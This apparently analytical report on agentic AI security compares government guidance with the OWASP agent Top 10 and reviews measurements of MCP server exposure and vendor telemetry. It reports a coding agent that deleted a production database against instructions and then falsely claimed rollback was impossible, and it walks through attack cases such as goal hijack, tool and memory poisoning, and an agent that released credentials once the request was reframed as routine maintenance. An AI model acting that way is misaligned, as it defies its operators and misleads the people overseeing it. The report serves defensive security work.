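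Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. The agencies describe a system in which planning, retrieval and execution agents pass work to one another. A small coordination flaw makes them replan the same work repeatedly until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then make up results, which others accept as true. One agent then selects a malicious or badly configured tool, whose output carries harmful instructions to another agent and exposes sensitive documents. Attackers can make agents more likely to select a malicious tool by giving it a persuasive description or a name close to that of a trusted tool.

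Accountability risks arise when it is hard to establish why something happened and who is responsible. If several agents contribute to a mistaken payment, each with its own partial log, investigators may not be able to tell which agent or design decision caused it. Longer logs don't necessarily help, because much of what agents record is repetitive. The agencies also put the model's factual errors in this category, which is an odd fit because a wrong account balance can do harm even if the company can trace its source.

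### The OWASP Top 10 for agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a community led by a nonprofit foundation that publishes free security guidance. Microsoft says OWASP's Top 10 lists have become a common baseline in security programmes. OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, and this edition is still current almost a year later. It is separate from OWASP's older list for applications built on language models. The first nine examples here come from *Agentic Security* by Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads the work on the agentic list.

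1. *Agent goal hijack*: an attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do. An employee asks for a summary of an email thread, one message in the thread asks for the full conversation with earlier attachments, and the agent sends them out of the company.
2. *Tool misuse and exploitation*: the agent does harm with a tool it may legitimately use. An attacker's input leads it to treat valid records as old ones, so it deletes them during a clean-up and sends the data to an outsider.
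3. *Identity and privilege abuse*: an agent acts with authority it should not have. A coding assistant hands a task to a less privileged agent and accidentally passes on a powerful access token. An attacker then gets the second agent to make a private code repository public.
4. *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities*: an outside component changes what the agent does. A tool for GitHub returns output that an attacker has made to look like the next steps of the job, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials.
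5. *Unexpected code execution*: the agent runs code that its owner never meant it to run. The open-source agent AutoGPT visits a web page that tells it to download and run a script, and the script breaks out of its container onto the host computer.
6. *Memory and context poisoning*: false information in the agent's memory affects its later work. An attacker plants text in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini, which still gives wrong answers weeks later.
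7. *Insecure inter-agent communication*: agents accept messages without checking who sent them or whether someone altered them. An attacker registers a fake agent with a copied description, and other agents send it privileged instructions.
8. *Cascading failures*: one error spreads through connected agents. A detection agent mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack, and other agents respond by isolating networks and shutting down services.
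9. *Human-agent trust exploitation*: a person approves something harmful because the agent sounds sure. An assistant with a poisoned memory reports that a supplier payment meets company policy, and an employee approves the fraudulent payment.
10. *Rogue agents*: an agent departs from its purpose and keeps working. In an example from Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a security vendor's guide to the list, an agent that is supposed to cut costs decides that backups are waste.

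### Who wrote the OWASP list

More than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies contributed to OWASP's list over more than a year, according to its press release (OWASP, 2025). The expert review board included people from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco. The many participants in OWASP's public consultation included Airbus, JPMorgan and the British cyber security agency NCSC. The NCSC later co-wrote the joint guidance, which recommends OWASP's material for analysing threats. The agreement between the two lists is therefore weaker evidence than if their writers had worked independently.

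Several of the people involved work for companies that sell agent security. Keren Katz, another co-lead, manages AI security at Tenable, and Michael Bargury of the review board is chief technology officer of Zenity. Some endorsements in the press release also advertise the endorser's own product. These companies see attacks that outsiders don't, so their experience is useful, but they also benefit when customers worry about new categories of risk.

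Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, write that the risks are "not theoretical" and name a real case for six of the ten entries. Cycode describes these cases more cautiously. Nobody confirmed that attackers had used EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker did get destructive instructions into Amazon's coding assistant, but a formatting error kept them from running. The AutoGPT and Gemini cases were research. The clearest damage came from a coding agent that deleted a production database with no attacker involved. As of December 2025, the named cases were better evidence that these attacks could work than that criminals were profiting from them.

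### What the 2026 state report changed

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, from June 2026, left the ten entries unchanged and added evidence. The 2025 edition listed plausible threats, while the new one ties nearly every category to published flaws, vendor advisories or breach reports, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. Zenity's announcement, *AMA Webinar*, says the new edition also has a running record of incidents, a revised classification of agents and a model for judging how well a company governs its agents. The announcement describes most agentic risks in 2025 as "still hypothetical", which seems to conflict with what OWASP wrote when it launched the list.

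The state report connects prompt injection to six of the ten entries. A company that assigns each entry to a different team could therefore have six teams working on the same weakness. Measures against one entry may also help with several others.

OWASP also surveyed 53 agent projects on GitHub, including 28 coding agents. The workflow platform n8n had the most security advisories (public notices of flaws), with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22 and AutoGPT with 15. These counts do not show that n8n is less safe than a project with no advisories, because a popular project tends to collect more of them as more people examine it, and a careful developer may publish flaws that another would fix quietly. The state report links the counts to adoption and community activity as well as autonomy, according to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance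 for Security*.

### How the two lists fit together

The joint guidance does not match its categories to OWASP's entries. Going by the mechanisms that each describes, they correspond roughly as follows.

| Agencies' category | Closest OWASP entries | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Identity and privilege abuse; tool misuse | The agencies start from excess access, OWASP from its abuse |
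| Design and configuration | Supply chain vulnerabilities; unexpected code execution | OWASP has no separate entry for stored permissions or weak separation |
| Behaviour | Goal hijack; tool misuse; memory poisoning; rogue agents | The agencies give more room to misunderstandings and badly chosen goals |
| Structure | Supply chain vulnerabilities; inter-agent communication; cascading failures | OWASP divides the category into particular failures |
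| Accountability | Human-agent trust exploitation, in part | OWASP has no entry for actions that nobody can trace |

The agencies' privilege and design categories describe conditions that an organisation creates before an incident, while most OWASP entries describe events at different stages of the incident itself. An attack often begins with a goal hijack and spreads through cascading failures. A single injected email can cause both, with tool misuse in between. An administrator setting up an agent will find the agencies' categories easier to turn into a checklist, but an investigator may prefer OWASP's because they describe the steps of an attack.

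OWASP's definitions usually involve an attacker, while the agencies give more space to accidents, such as the agent that disables updates to keep a server running. The distinction matters less for cascading failures, since either an attacker or the model's own mistake could cause the false alarm in Sotiropoulos's example. The lists also define "rogue agents" differently. The agencies mean an agent that an attacker has compromised and that misleads other agents, whereas OWASP includes an agent that goes wrong by itself.

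A company with one agent can set aside insecure inter-agent communication and most of what OWASP writes about cascading failures. The agencies' category of structural risks is harder to set aside because it also covers the tools and outside components that a single agent uses.

### One deletion, several categories

In 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing. It then invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use this as their example of a rogue agent. Cycode classifies it as a cascading failure because one wrong action led to others, although no second agent was involved. The incident also fits the category of tool misuse, since the agent did the damage with access it already had.

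Four of the agencies' five categories apply, and the fifth, structure, does not seem to. The agent had permission to delete production data (privilege), and the system did not block its access to that data during the freeze (design). The agent disregarded an instruction (behaviour), and its false reports obscured what had happened (accountability).

A company that treats the deletion as rogue behaviour may look for a more obedient model or add monitoring, while one that treats it as a privilege problem will remove the agent's permission to delete production data, which works however the model behaves. The state report, as Help Net Security describes it, comes close to the second view. An attacker using prompt injection could exploit the same permissions that allowed the accident, so OWASP wants safety and security teams to work together on systems that act autonomously on production data.

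Incident counts by OWASP entry depend partly on whether analysts classify by cause or by result, and on whether they allow more than one label. Two analysts can count the same deletion under different headings, and Cycode treats the Amazon case as both tool misuse and a supply chain attack.

### What the lists cannot say about frequency and cost

A security team with a limited budget needs to know how likely each failure is and what it would cost, but expert lists can't supply either figure. OWASP's 2026 list for language model applications again ranked prompt injection first despite limited incidents, as Coker (2026) noted in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Experts may rank a rare attack highly because it could do great damage or because they expect it to spread. Incidents may also be undercounted because victims don't notice attacks or keep them quiet.

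Excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than it needs, rose from sixth place to third in the same list, according to *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026). This may be because more companies have suffered from it, more are using agents, or the experts have changed their minds.

Sotiropoulos rates eight kinds of agent by "risk complexity". Assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot get the lowest rating, and networks of agents from different organisations get the highest, "critical". Yet his example of goal hijack is a variant of EchoLeak, the attack on Copilot. A simple product with many users could well cause more incidents in total than a complex one that few companies run.

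Observations from real systems can correct such judgements. Microsoft (2026) published ten configuration mistakes that it repeatedly sees in organisations, including agents that are shared too widely and agents that anyone can use without logging in. Companies that build agents with other tools may make different mistakes. A public index, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, contains more than 7,000 disclosed incidents and matches them to OWASP's entries. Calculating a rate from such a count would also require knowing how many agents were running, for how long and with what access. The agencies acknowledge that information about threats to agents is still developing and may miss attacks that are unique to agents.

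### Low-risk tasks only?

The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* describes this advice as a warning to use agents only where strictly necessary.

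The guidance limits agents to low-risk work in its introduction but is less strict elsewhere. Its conclusion recommends "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", and other passages describe how companies should expand an agent's autonomy in stages and approve high-stakes actions. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) treats low-risk work as a starting point, which is the only reading consistent with the advice on high-stakes actions.

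Agents are already used in ways the strict version would rule out. According to the guidance, they increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The Cloud Security Alliance cites reports that more than half of agents access sensitive information and that 90 per cent have broader permissions than they need. Consumer agents such as Dots and Muse read private mail and can make purchases. Even an ordinary support agent would fail the strict version, because it has to look up customers' records.

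Vendors argue that companies can manage the risk and should do so early. Microsoft writes that agents are moving quickly from pilots to production, and that early governance lets teams "scale innovation confidently". Its Copilot Studio limits agents to predefined actions, and an agent cannot change its own logic unless someone republishes it. In OWASP's press release, the head of the start-up Sondera praises the Top 10 for helping companies move from cautious experiments to large-scale use. Microsoft and Sondera both earn money when customers deploy more agents. The agencies have the opposite incentive, since they will face criticism after a serious breach but not for productivity gains that companies missed.

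The vendors' case is still partly right, because the sensitivity of the data is a poor measure of the possible harm. A support agent restricted to the record and address of the customer who wrote can leak very little, even though it handles private data. An agent that can run any command on a production server could stop the whole business without seeing any private data. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) explains OWASP's own principle of "least agency" as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This principle would permit the support agent and restrict the one on the server.

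The agencies' best reply is that an agent's security is nearly impossible to validate reliably, because the results of current evaluations can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. This objection is strong where safety depends on the model's judgement, as when an agent decides which customers deserve a refund, but much weaker where ordinary software enforces the limit. For example, a company can test whether its email tool refuses every address except the customer's, and the result does not depend on how someone words a prompt.

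## What scans of public tools and servers show

Outsiders can often see the tools an agent uses, even though they can't see its prompts, credentials or logs. Many agents find tools through MCP, and developers publish MCP servers on code-sharing sites or run them at public internet addresses. Researchers have collected thousands of these servers to find out what agents can do with them and how well operators protect them.

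### Finding a server and checking how it responds

Some researchers start from published code. Developers put servers on GitHub, list them in directories such as Smithery and the Official MCP Registry, and upload them to npm and PyPI, where JavaScript and Python programmers get software. Anyone can copy the tool descriptions without contacting a running server. These descriptions show what a tool is meant to do, but not whether anyone uses it.

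Other researchers look for running servers using Shodan and FOFA, search engines that contact huge numbers of internet addresses and store the replies. The researchers search the stored replies for signs of MCP, then send each candidate the opening message that an agent's client would send. A genuine MCP server replies with its protocol version and the kinds of function it offers.

A researcher who finds an exposed server can stop there, ask for its list of tools, or call a tool to see whether it works. Some servers list their tools for anyone but refuse to run them without a credential, so a figure for "open" servers depends heavily on where the researcher stopped. According to Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, about 70 per cent of exposed servers return their full list of tools to an anonymous caller, about 42 per cent return real data when the caller uses a tool, and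 about 10 per cent expose a sensitive system. Wiz sells cloud security and does not give the number of servers behind these percentages.

Unknown parties run similar searches. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, where security specialists share observations, reviewed 14 days of logs from one small web host and found that someone had been systematically looking for MCP servers on it, although it had none.

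### Tools that read and tools that act

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 tools by what they let an agent do. Stein, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, collected 73,338 candidates from Smithery and from GitHub projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star. A language model removed entries that were only documentation or unrelated code, and 19,388 servers with clearly described tools remained.

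The model then sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read or fetch data, reasoning tools calculate or plan, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning each sorted 100 items without seeing the model's answers, and their answers matched the model's 81 per cent of the time. About half of the published tools are perception tools, 36 per cent are action tools, and most of the rest are reasoning tools.

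Published tools may have no users, so Stein also collected monthly download counts from npm and PyPI, which were available for 3,854 of the servers. Action tools made up 27 per cent of downloads in November 2024 and 65 per cent in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, the share rose from 21 to 71 per cent. Total downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

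The 65 per cent is a share of installed tools, so it doesn't show how much of their time agents spend acting. npm and PyPI count installations of a whole server, and Stein treats each installation as one use of every tool on it. If a server has 15 tools for clicking and typing in a browser and five for reading pages, each installation adds 15 uses to the action group, even if the agent only reads. Thirteen servers made up 79 per cent of the npm downloads, so a mistake in classifying one of them could shift the result. The growth came mainly from tools that control a browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. The safest reading is that developers increasingly install tools that could let an agent do almost anything a person can do on a screen.

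Most action tools support work of medium consequence, such as administering computer systems. Payment tools are an exception, and the number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein developed this part of the monitoring with the Bank of England, which wants early signs of agents moving money.

An agent with only "reading" tools can still meet all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, because an internet search counts as reading in this classification but can also send stolen data out.

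MCP lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, which would help a runtime decide when to ask the user for approval. Many developers leave the labels out. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found no labels on 58.8 per cent of 2,766 tools. The servers in this sample labelled either all of their tools or none. A company that wants approval before every action may therefore have to sort many tools itself.

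### Why a listing or a download is not a deployment

Public directories are large, but many of their entries are invalid. Baidu's MCP World had 45,340 entries, according to *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026). *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 49 per cent of 17,630 entries were valid, and that the rest were abandoned, placeholders or otherwise unusable.

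Afsar drew 400 installable servers at random from the Official MCP Registry and tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. Of these, 195 (49%) worked, 150 failed to start properly and 53 needed credentials. A few more might have worked on a second attempt. In a hand-picked set of 24 well-known servers, 16 (67%) worked, so studies that use popular servers overstate the share of all servers that work.

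The share of remotely hosted servers that are reachable varies by directory. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that only 76 of 179 listed addresses were reachable, but 150 of the 179 came from one directory, Smithery. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 hosted servers at random from the official registry in October 2026 and found that 40 were unreachable.

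Download counts can overstate or understate how much a tool is used with real data. A company that sets up a fresh machine for every software test may download the same package hundreds of times a week without giving an agent any real data. A hosted server may have thousands of users and no downloads, and ready-made connectors in Claude or ChatGPT do not appear in the npm figures either. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, and checked this by comparing downloads with recorded uses on Smithery. Software and other IT tools made up 90 per cent of downloads but 80 per cent of uses, so downloads do lean towards developer tools.

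### How many servers answer strangers

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* is the source of the most quoted estimate of running servers, over 21,000. Censys runs a search engine like Shodan and sells access to its data. It began looking for MCP on 24 April 2026 and had found 12,520 services four days later and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Adoption can hardly have grown that fast, so most of the increase probably came from scanners covering more of the internet. One address hosted 177 of the services, so there are fewer operators than services.

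Censys counted servers that answered without a login and read their lists of tools, but did not call any of the tools. It sorted the services by matching tool names against patterns, and by this method 687 of the first 12,520 offered control of a computer, for instance by running commands. Only about 90 advertised tools with names as plain as "run_command", and some of those may not work. Another server displayed what looked like a company's production passwords but was most likely a honeypot, a decoy that security researchers set up to attract attackers.

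A random sample gives a better idea of proportions. Of the 1,000 servers that Wang and colleagues contacted in October, 626 responded without credentials and 292 required them. If the same share applied to all 31,326 eligible hosted servers, about 19,600 would respond without credentials. This is close to the Censys figure, but the two populations only partly overlap. A month later, 549 of the same 1,000 servers responded without credentials and 275 required them, while the number of unreachable servers had risen from 40 to 119.

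Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, looked at how servers check their callers. Searches in Shodan and FOFA gave them 28,715 candidates, of which 7,973 proved to be live MCP servers. When two researchers reviewed 100 of these by hand, they found one mistake. The servers divided as follows:

- 3,233 (40.6 per cent) had no authentication,
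- 2,312 (29.0 per cent) used a fixed token or API key, and
- 2,428 (30.5 per cent) used OAuth.

The team examined a random sample of the servers without authentication. Most were tests or demonstrations with no visible sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer-management system, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

A server that requires no login does the most damage when it holds a powerful credential for the system behind it. Wiz found one that returned a named person's retirement-account balance without a login. The database or mail system receives its usual credential and a well-formed request, so the theft causes no failed logins and probably no alert. The attacker can call the tool directly, without having to mislead a model. Some servers offer an agent as a tool, which does put a model in between. One such agent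 refused a direct request for cloud credentials but provided them when Wiz's researchers described the same step as routine maintenance.

### Login flaws in 119 servers

Even when a server requires a login, the login can be faulty. After a user approves access through OAuth, the service sends a short-lived code to the application's return address, and the application exchanges the code for an access token. Because many applications connect to MCP servers, some servers let new applications register automatically. Zhou and colleagues found signs of this feature on 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers and tested only those, because registering by hand with the others would have taken too long.

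They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out not to need a login, and 7 that behaved abnormally. They could not test another 573, including 316 behind company access controls. This left 119 servers, about 5 per cent of those with OAuth. All 119 had at least one confirmed flaw.

| Flaw | Servers (of 119) | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can register an application with any return address | 114 | A victim's login code goes to the attacker |
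| The server does not insist on PKCE, a one-time proof that ties the code to the application that asked for it | 81 | A stolen code is enough to get a token |
| The approval page does not show where the code will go | 72 | The user approves a malicious program without noticing |
| The server does not check the return address strictly | 28 | The code goes to an address the attacker chose |
| The server accepts applications that never registered | 12 | An attacker's program passes as a familiar one |
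| The server requires PKCE, but its own login to the service behind it does not use it | 12 | The protection of the whole chain is weaker |
| An attacker can alter the return address during a login to an outside service | 7 | The attacker takes over access to the user's account |
| A login code works more than once | 6 | A thief can reuse a code |
| The marker that ties a login to a session is missing or predictable | 3 | The attacker can link a victim's session to the wrong account |

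To find these flaws, the researchers connected a coding assistant to each server and recorded the login traffic. Their software reconstructed each login, looked for missing protections, and sent altered requests to see whether the server accepted them. A person checked the approval page by eye. The software raised 379 alerts, and manual checks confirmed 325 of them, though the counts in the table add up to 335. The team used its own accounts and stopped before any step that would have given it access to another person's data, so "confirmed" means that a server accepted something it should have refused. In most of the attacks, the attacker would also have to get a user to open a prepared link and approve the access.

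These flaws are more dangerous in combination. If a server both sends codes to the wrong address and does not require PKCE, an attacker who tricks a user can take over that user's access. The researchers reported the flaws that had practical consequences, and nine of them received entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities.

The finding that every server was flawed applies only to the 119 servers in the sample. All of them had automatic registration, where the most common flaw occurs, and the sample excluded servers behind company access controls, which may well be better run. A company whose own server has automatic registration still has good reason to check which return addresses the server accepts.

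### An audit of 414 servers

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent security researcher, looked beyond the login and called the servers' tools. Padilla combined eleven sources, including Shodan, FOFA, Censys and the main directories, and scanned four times in July 2026. The scans found 640 different live servers. Padilla ran automated tests for nine kinds of weakness on 414 of them, leaving out tests that try to overload a server.

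The most prominent result is that 380 of the 414 servers, or 91.8 per cent, lacked OAuth. Many of these servers may still require an API key or a fixed token, so this is not the share that anyone can use, although Padilla at one point calls them "unauthenticated". In the third scan, tools ran without any credential on 106 of 464 servers, or 23 per cent.

About 70 per cent of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found lacked OAuth. Padilla's share is higher, probably in large part because of how the sample was selected. A server counted as live only if it answered an opening message sent without credentials, so most servers that require an OAuth login at that point were excluded before the audit.

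| Other findings | Servers (of 414) | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts malformed messages | 52 | Error messages may reveal internal details |
| Tool poisoning | 47 | A tool's description contains instructions to the agent, or the tools change after the user has approved them |
| Command injection | 38 | A caller can run commands or database queries of their own |
| Weak checks on input | 31 | Unexpected input reaches the server's code |
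| Forged requests through the server | 29 | A caller reaches internal systems, sometimes including cloud credentials |
| Manipulated file or resource addresses | 24 | A caller reads files outside the permitted area |
| Prompt injection through a tool's output | 22 | The output steers the agent that reads it |
| Exposed tokens | 18 | A caller obtains keys to other systems |
| Supply chain indicators | 14 | A compromised component could change what the server does |

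Tool poisoning and prompt injection work through the agent, so they threaten anyone who connects an agent to the server. Most of the other problems mainly threaten the server's owner, because an attacker can reach the owner's data and systems without an agent.

These counts come from automated tests, and Padilla has not yet measured how often the tests are wrong. For example, they counted a server as poisoned if its tool list changed without notice, even though the change may have been harmless. Padilla reviewed the strongest findings by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the developers, and 19 of these are now public. One, which the developer has fixed, was in a document-search server that passed search terms straight into its database.

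Manual checks matter because alerts about MCP servers vary widely in quality. Zhou and colleagues confirmed 86 per cent of their alerts. Afsar cites a larger study in which manual checks confirmed fewer than half of the sampled alerts from MCP security scanners. The security vendor Trend Micro used AI to search more than 19,000 code repositories, and its *Hunt Them All* reports that only 4.1 per cent of the flaws the AI identified were exploitable. The company estimates that between 3.1 and 8.6 per cent of the repositories contain an exploitable flaw.

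Padilla also reports 687 tools that can run system commands without a login. Censys, one of Padilla's sources, had published the same number in the spring for services that offer control of a computer, in a population almost 20 times as large. Padilla's figure should therefore not count as independent confirmation.

The 640 servers that Padilla found are about 3 per cent of the estimated 21,000, and the 414 audited are about 2 per cent. Both shares are rough because the estimate dates from May and the audit from July. The 414 are not a random sample, because Padilla found servers largely through public listings and addresses that contain "mcp", so multiplying the 38 cases of command injection by 50 would not give a total for the internet. The 119 servers with login flaws don't belong in this calculation because they required a login, and Censys counted servers that answered without one.

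### Servers that scans miss

A company's internal MCP servers are normally behind a firewall, where none of these scans can reach them. The scans of running servers also miss those that people run on their own computers, which in August 2026 still made up at least 44 per cent of the official registry, according to Afsar. The servers that accept connections from anyone include many test projects and some that were exposed by mistake, so a scan of them is bound to find weaker protection than a survey of all servers would. Some internal servers may be just as weak, but an attacker would first have to get into the network or mislead an agent already inside it.

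Many open servers also seem to be short-lived. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's third scan, 193 had disappeared three days later. The scanning itself may explain part of this, since the number of live servers rose from 140 to 464 and fell to 296 within six days, while the list of candidates grew only slightly. In the random sample that Wang and colleagues followed, about 9 per cent of servers reachable in October were unreachable a month later.

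The scanner's request can also affect which version of MCP it finds, because a server normally accepts the version a client requests if the server supports it. Wiz found that nearly all exposed servers used the original version, and gives that version's lack of authorization rules as a reason for the missing logins. Censys found the original version on only 8 per cent of services and the March 2025 version on 89 per cent. When Wang and colleagues requested the November 2025 version, almost two thirds of the servers that replied accepted it. The version figures may therefore reflect what each scanner requested more than how old the servers are.

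MCP's July 2026 release removed the opening exchange that most of these scans relied on. Wang and colleagues therefore sent both the old opening message and its replacement. In October, 499 of the 626 open servers answered only the old message, 98 answered both, and 29 answered only the new one. A scanner that sent only the old message would have missed about 5 per cent of the open servers. That share will grow as operators switch off the old exchange, but the protocol sets no deadline for doing so.

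## What security vendors observe inside their customers' systems

Public scans can't reach a company's internal agents, but a company can give a security vendor access to look for them. The vendor's software automatically records data, called telemetry, and many vendors combine this data across their customers and publish statistics. The statistics describe agents that companies actually run, with working credentials. They leave out companies that didn't buy the product, and the vendors earn money from the problems they find.

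### Four sources of telemetry

Vendors gather data in four main ways, and each misses some agents.

| Source | What a vendor can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Account permissions, such as the OAuth grants in Google Workspace | Which employee let which application read or change what | API keys pasted into an agent's settings, and what the application did with its access |
| Settings of agent platforms, such as Zapier | An agent's creator, trigger and connections, and often its last run | Platforms the vendor isn't connected to, and agents that employees write themselves |
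| Software on employees' computers | Installed programs, running processes and configuration files | Agents that run in the cloud, and computers without the software |
| Web traffic | Visits to a website, or connections out of a company's network | The user's instructions, and data that moves directly between two cloud services |

An agent that a manager builds inside a customer-management system appears in that platform's settings but not on the manager's laptop. A coding agent that a developer runs with a personal API key may appear only on the developer's laptop. Two vendors can therefore find different agents in the same company and both undercount the total.

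Vendors also differ in what they call an agent. Cyberhaven reports that, at its customers, the number of people using desktop apps such as Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot grew by 43.2 per cent from January to June 2026. It calls these apps agentic, but people can also use them just to ask questions.

### Agents with their creators' access

Nudge Security sells software that finds and manages the cloud and AI tools a company's employees use. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) describes the company's *AI Adoption in Practice 2026*, which uses anonymised, aggregated telemetry from customers. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44 per cent had more than ten. At most about 6 per cent had eight to ten, so these customers seem to divide into those with a few agents and those with many.

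This median leaves out customers without agents. If fewer than half of Nudge's customers have an agent, the median for all its customers is zero. Neither Markovic nor *AI adoption in practice* (2026), Nudge Security's own summary of a February edition, gives the number of customers.

The agents ran on 15 platforms, including Atlassian's Rovo, Zapier, Cursor and ChatGPT. More than half of the organisations with agents had them on at least two platforms, so their security teams have to check multiple consoles, each with its own way of setting permissions.

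Some platforms give an agent its own account, but agents often work through the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who built them, or through a connection that a team shares. Markovic gives no percentage for how often this happens. In a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks, 53 per cent of respondents said that agents' activity appears in the logs under a developer's identity or access token (Riley, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*).

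If a sales manager builds an agent to write a weekly summary, the agent can access whatever the manager can, perhaps including every customer's contract. The agent has no account of its own in the company's directory. Log entries name only the manager, so Nudge's customers have the same problem with logs that South described.

Nudge also looked at AI vendors' links to company data and found at least one Anthropic integration in 74 per cent of organisations and an OpenAI integration in 67 per cent, most often with Google Workspace. The February edition had reported higher figures, 77.8 per cent for Anthropic and 96 per cent for OpenAI, but it counted any presence of a vendor rather than connections to company systems, so the difference does not show a decline.

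Most of these links are OAuth grants, which let the AI vendor's servers fetch mail or files directly from Google's servers. The data never crosses the company's own network, so a filter there can't inspect or block it. To follow Willison's advice and cut off an agent's ways of sending data out, a company has to narrow the grant or restrict the agent on the platform where it runs.

Many access grants remain active after the employee stops using the tool. In the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach, attackers used stolen tokens from this kind of grant to take data from hundreds of companies.

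### Dormant agents

In October Arrakis Security (2026) announced that 76 per cent of AI agents are dormant but keep their credentials and connections. It counted an agent as dormant if it was enabled in a customer's production system but its last recorded run was at least 60 days earlier. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Arrakis examined "thousands of agents" over 12 weeks, but does not give the exact number of agents or customers.

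An agent that prepares a quarterly report runs about every 90 days, so it can count as dormant after 60 days even when it is working as its owner intended. Arrakis also found that 44 per cent of agents had not run for 180 days, which is better evidence that people have abandoned them. The study was shorter than 180 days, so this figure must rely on older run records, and gaps in those records could make an agent look idle for longer than it was.

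A dormant agent does harm only if someone starts it or steals its credentials. Many agents start through a webhook, a web address that receives notices from other programs, for instance when a customer fills in a form. The sender can sign each notice cryptographically so the agent's platform can check where it came from. Without a signature, anyone who knows the address may be able to start the agent, and if the model reads the notice, the sender can also try prompt injection. Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook.

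Several of Arrakis's percentages refer only to part of the sample. If they all come from the same set of agents, they convert as follows.

| Finding | As reported | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|
| No run for 60 days | 76% of enabled agents | 76% |
| No run for 60 days, and an outsider can start the agent through an unsigned webhook | About a quarter of dormant agents | About 19% |
| At least one unsecured trigger | 22.9% of agents | 22.9% |
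| At least one sensitive connection | 70% of agents | 70% |
| Sensitive connection without verified data loss prevention | 99.4% of agents with a sensitive connection | 69.6% |
| Sensitive connection with verified data loss prevention | 0.6% of agents with a sensitive connection | 0.4% |

Since 76 and 70 per cent add up to 146, at least 46 per cent of the agents must be both dormant and connected to something sensitive. An unsecured trigger combined with a sensitive connection is more dangerous, but the published figures show only that between 0 and 22.9 per cent of the agents have both. Arrakis could settle this by publishing the exact share.

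Data loss prevention software looks for material such as card numbers or customer lists in outgoing data, and blocks or reports it. Arrakis found no verified protection of this kind on 99.4 per cent of the agents with sensitive connections. That figure may partly reflect how rarely Arrakis can confirm protection, since some customers may have it inside the storage service itself or in another vendor's product that Arrakis can't check. Others may well have none, and Nudge's findings make real gaps plausible, because network filters can't inspect links between cloud services. Either way, a test that nearly every agent fails doesn't help a company decide which ones to fix first.

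"Sensitive" is a broad label too. It covers cloud storage, marketing platforms, and AI and language-model services. An agent might therefore count as having a sensitive connection only because it sends text to a model, which nearly every agent must do.

Nineteen per cent of the agents used API keys or tokens that never expire and were written into the agent's configuration. Some agents could also hand a task to another agent with its own credentials and receive an answer drawn from data they could not open themselves. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, because an outsider who starts a forgotten agent with few permissions may be able to use a more powerful agent's access.

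The security company Token Security similarly found that 65.4 per cent of the "agentic chatbots" it studied had never been used since their creation, although their credentials still worked (Help Net Security, *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, 2026). Its measure differs from Arrakis's, whose dormant agents may include some that worked daily for a year. Both findings suggest that many companies create agents more readily than they remove them, which Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, attributes to nobody owning the agents in most companies. Switching off an agent that has been idle for half a year should cause little disruption, once someone has checked that it isn't waiting for a rare event.

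### Agents that don't identify themselves

Arkose Labs protects the websites of companies such as Meta, Roblox and Expedia against fraud and bots. The agents in its data therefore mostly work for the public and reach company systems only from outside, as customers do. *Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are* (Hinton, 2026) describes Arkose's first report on agents, which covers July to September 2026 and draws on logins, registrations, checkouts, password resets and one-time passcodes. Arkose publishes percentages and growth multiples but no counts.

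About one in 5,200 of these sessions came from a named AI agent, but 65.2 per cent of Arkose's customers had seen agents on such pages by the end of September.

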